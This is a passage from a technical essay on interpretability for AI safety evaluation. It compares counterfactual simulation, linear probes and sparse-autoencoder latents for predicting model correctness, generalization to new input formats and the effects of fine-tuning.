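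$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y\big(t_i;\, V \leftarrow V(x)\big) = y_i^{*}\,\right]$$

Here $V(x)$ is the intermediate result on the new prompt, $t_i$ is a tested prompt, $y$ is the model's answer after the copy, and $y_i^{*}$ is the answer the mechanism predicts. The method, called counterfactual simulation, needs no examples of failure.

The table gives the AUROC for predicting correct answers on the price task. The first column of results is for the same kind of prompts as the tested set, and the second is for prompts with a different currency format, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

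| Predictor | Same format | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Linear probe on the last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Linear probe on the intermediate results | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Linear probe on unrelated parts of the activations | 0.595 | 0.556 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes on the last prompt token and on the intermediate results both beat counterfactual simulation on the familiar format. On the new format, they lost most of their advantage over guessing, while counterfactual simulation declined only slightly. An evaluator who chose a method using familiar inputs would have picked the wrong one, so the test needs to hold out whole formats.

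Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor for eight of the ten changes, including typos, translation and added distractions, that were made to the five tasks. Its advantage was smaller when researchers understood the mechanism less well. On a task where the model had to follow an instruction in a rephrased prompt, counterfactual simulation scored 0.772, compared with 0.739 for the model's confidence.

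For SAE comparisons, this suggests checking whether the new input's influential latents still play the same role. The evaluator could copy their values into tested inputs and see whether the responses change as expected, much as Bogdanov and Huang did between languages. But Huang and colleagues started with mechanisms that earlier work had identified, and their method checks specific steps of those mechanisms. For refusals, an evaluator would first have to establish which latents detect harm and how they lead to a refusal. Otherwise, the evaluator would have no predicted answer to compare with the model's response.

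### Latents that stop working on new data

An evaluator who selects latents on tested inputs assumes that they will represent the same concept on new ones. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* for a model's ability to recognize whether it can answer a question. They used SAEs with about 131,000 latents for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They chose the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages, using 1,000 of each.

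On similar questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. The researchers then tried four other datasets. At layer 31, several latents and the probe worked well on equations with missing variables. A few latents also did reasonably well on questions about real and invented celebrities, but the probe did badly. On yes/no questions about a passage, the chosen latents performed poorly.

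At layer 20, the researchers found latents that worked better for the equations, the celebrities and the yes/no questions than those selected using the original passages. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original dataset but did not beat the best single latent on the others. An evaluator could therefore compare a carefully chosen list of latents and still miss the relevant ones for a new kind of input. Repeating the selection on a few labeled examples of the new kind would reveal this.

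Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent did not activate on the French phrase at all, and it was weaker in every other language they tried than in English. Low overlap between an English sentence and its French translation would reflect a latent tied to English, even if the model understood both sentences.

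### SAEs compared with ordinary activations

The "living room" example comes from the most thorough comparison of SAEs with ordinary activations. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some classifiers used the original activations, and others used up to 128 SAE latents, chosen because their activations differed most between the two classes.

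With enough training data and balanced classes, an SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. But making SAE classifiers available as options slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They also gave no overall improvement when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, an SAE classifier did worse than logistic regression on the original activations. SAE classifiers also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets with a change such as a new language or altered names.

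The choice of baseline made a large difference. SAE classifiers that could use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text beat classifiers trained on the last token's original activations in 19.6% of 60 datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also combine original activations from all tokens. A validation test for overlap needs equally strong baselines, so if overlap uses the whole prompt, the cosine similarity and the probe should too.

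These results concern classification, whereas an overlap score can be used to find differences that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't need the labeled examples that a probe does. But the Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture don't need labeled unsafe examples either, and they did about as well as SAE latents in Chen and colleagues' tests. These two methods can also use information in the SAE's reconstruction error, which active sets leave out.

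SAE latents were clearly better than the alternatives in one result. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted how fine-tuning a model on one subject would affect its performance on others. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned three models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on 817 mathematics problems and measured the change in accuracy on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

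Their method makes its prediction before fine-tuning. First, it adds worked mathematics solutions to the model's prompt and finds the 100 latents that change most. In Qwen2.5 7B, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. Then it adds worked examples from another subject and measures how strongly the same 100 latents respond. A large response predicts a large change in performance on that subject.

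The predictions correlated with the actual changes at above 0.7 for all three models. Fine-tuning Qwen on programming problems or health conversations instead gave correlations of 0.77 and 0.71, respectively. Applying the first step to the original activations was less successful at finding what fine-tuning would change. A probe trained to predict the change in performance directly from either activations or latents showed no meaningful correlation. The advantage therefore came from using the SAE to find the latents that training would change, not just from replacing activations with latents.

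The correlations probably overstate how well the method would work for an arbitrary subject. Zhang and colleagues used the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which are easier to separate than those in between. The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. This mattered little in their main experiment because almost every subject got worse, with engineering falling by 12.0 percentage points in Llama and law by 3.7. With reinforcement learning, the correlation was low until they replaced the predicted latents with the ones that actually changed.

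The study supports a connection between shared latents and behavior at the level of whole subjects, but it doesn't show that overlap can predict which engineering questions the model will get wrong. The typo study has a similar limit. Accuracy was lower on average when more latents were active, but the study doesn't show which questions caused the drop. Safety evaluations usually need predictions for much narrower groups of inputs, and a correlation between averages can be high even if predictions within each group are useless.

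The stronger argument for SAEs is still that they show the evaluator what differs. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents this way to find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-generated text. The latent that best separated the two responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended with a period. They also found the flaw by looking at the tokens on which an ordinary probe was most active, but the SAE had already divided the signal into separate latents, many with public labels.

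If overlap does not improve predictions on held-out topics, an evaluator can use a probe or the distance between original activations to decide which inputs need testing. The SAE can still help explain why an input looks unusual.
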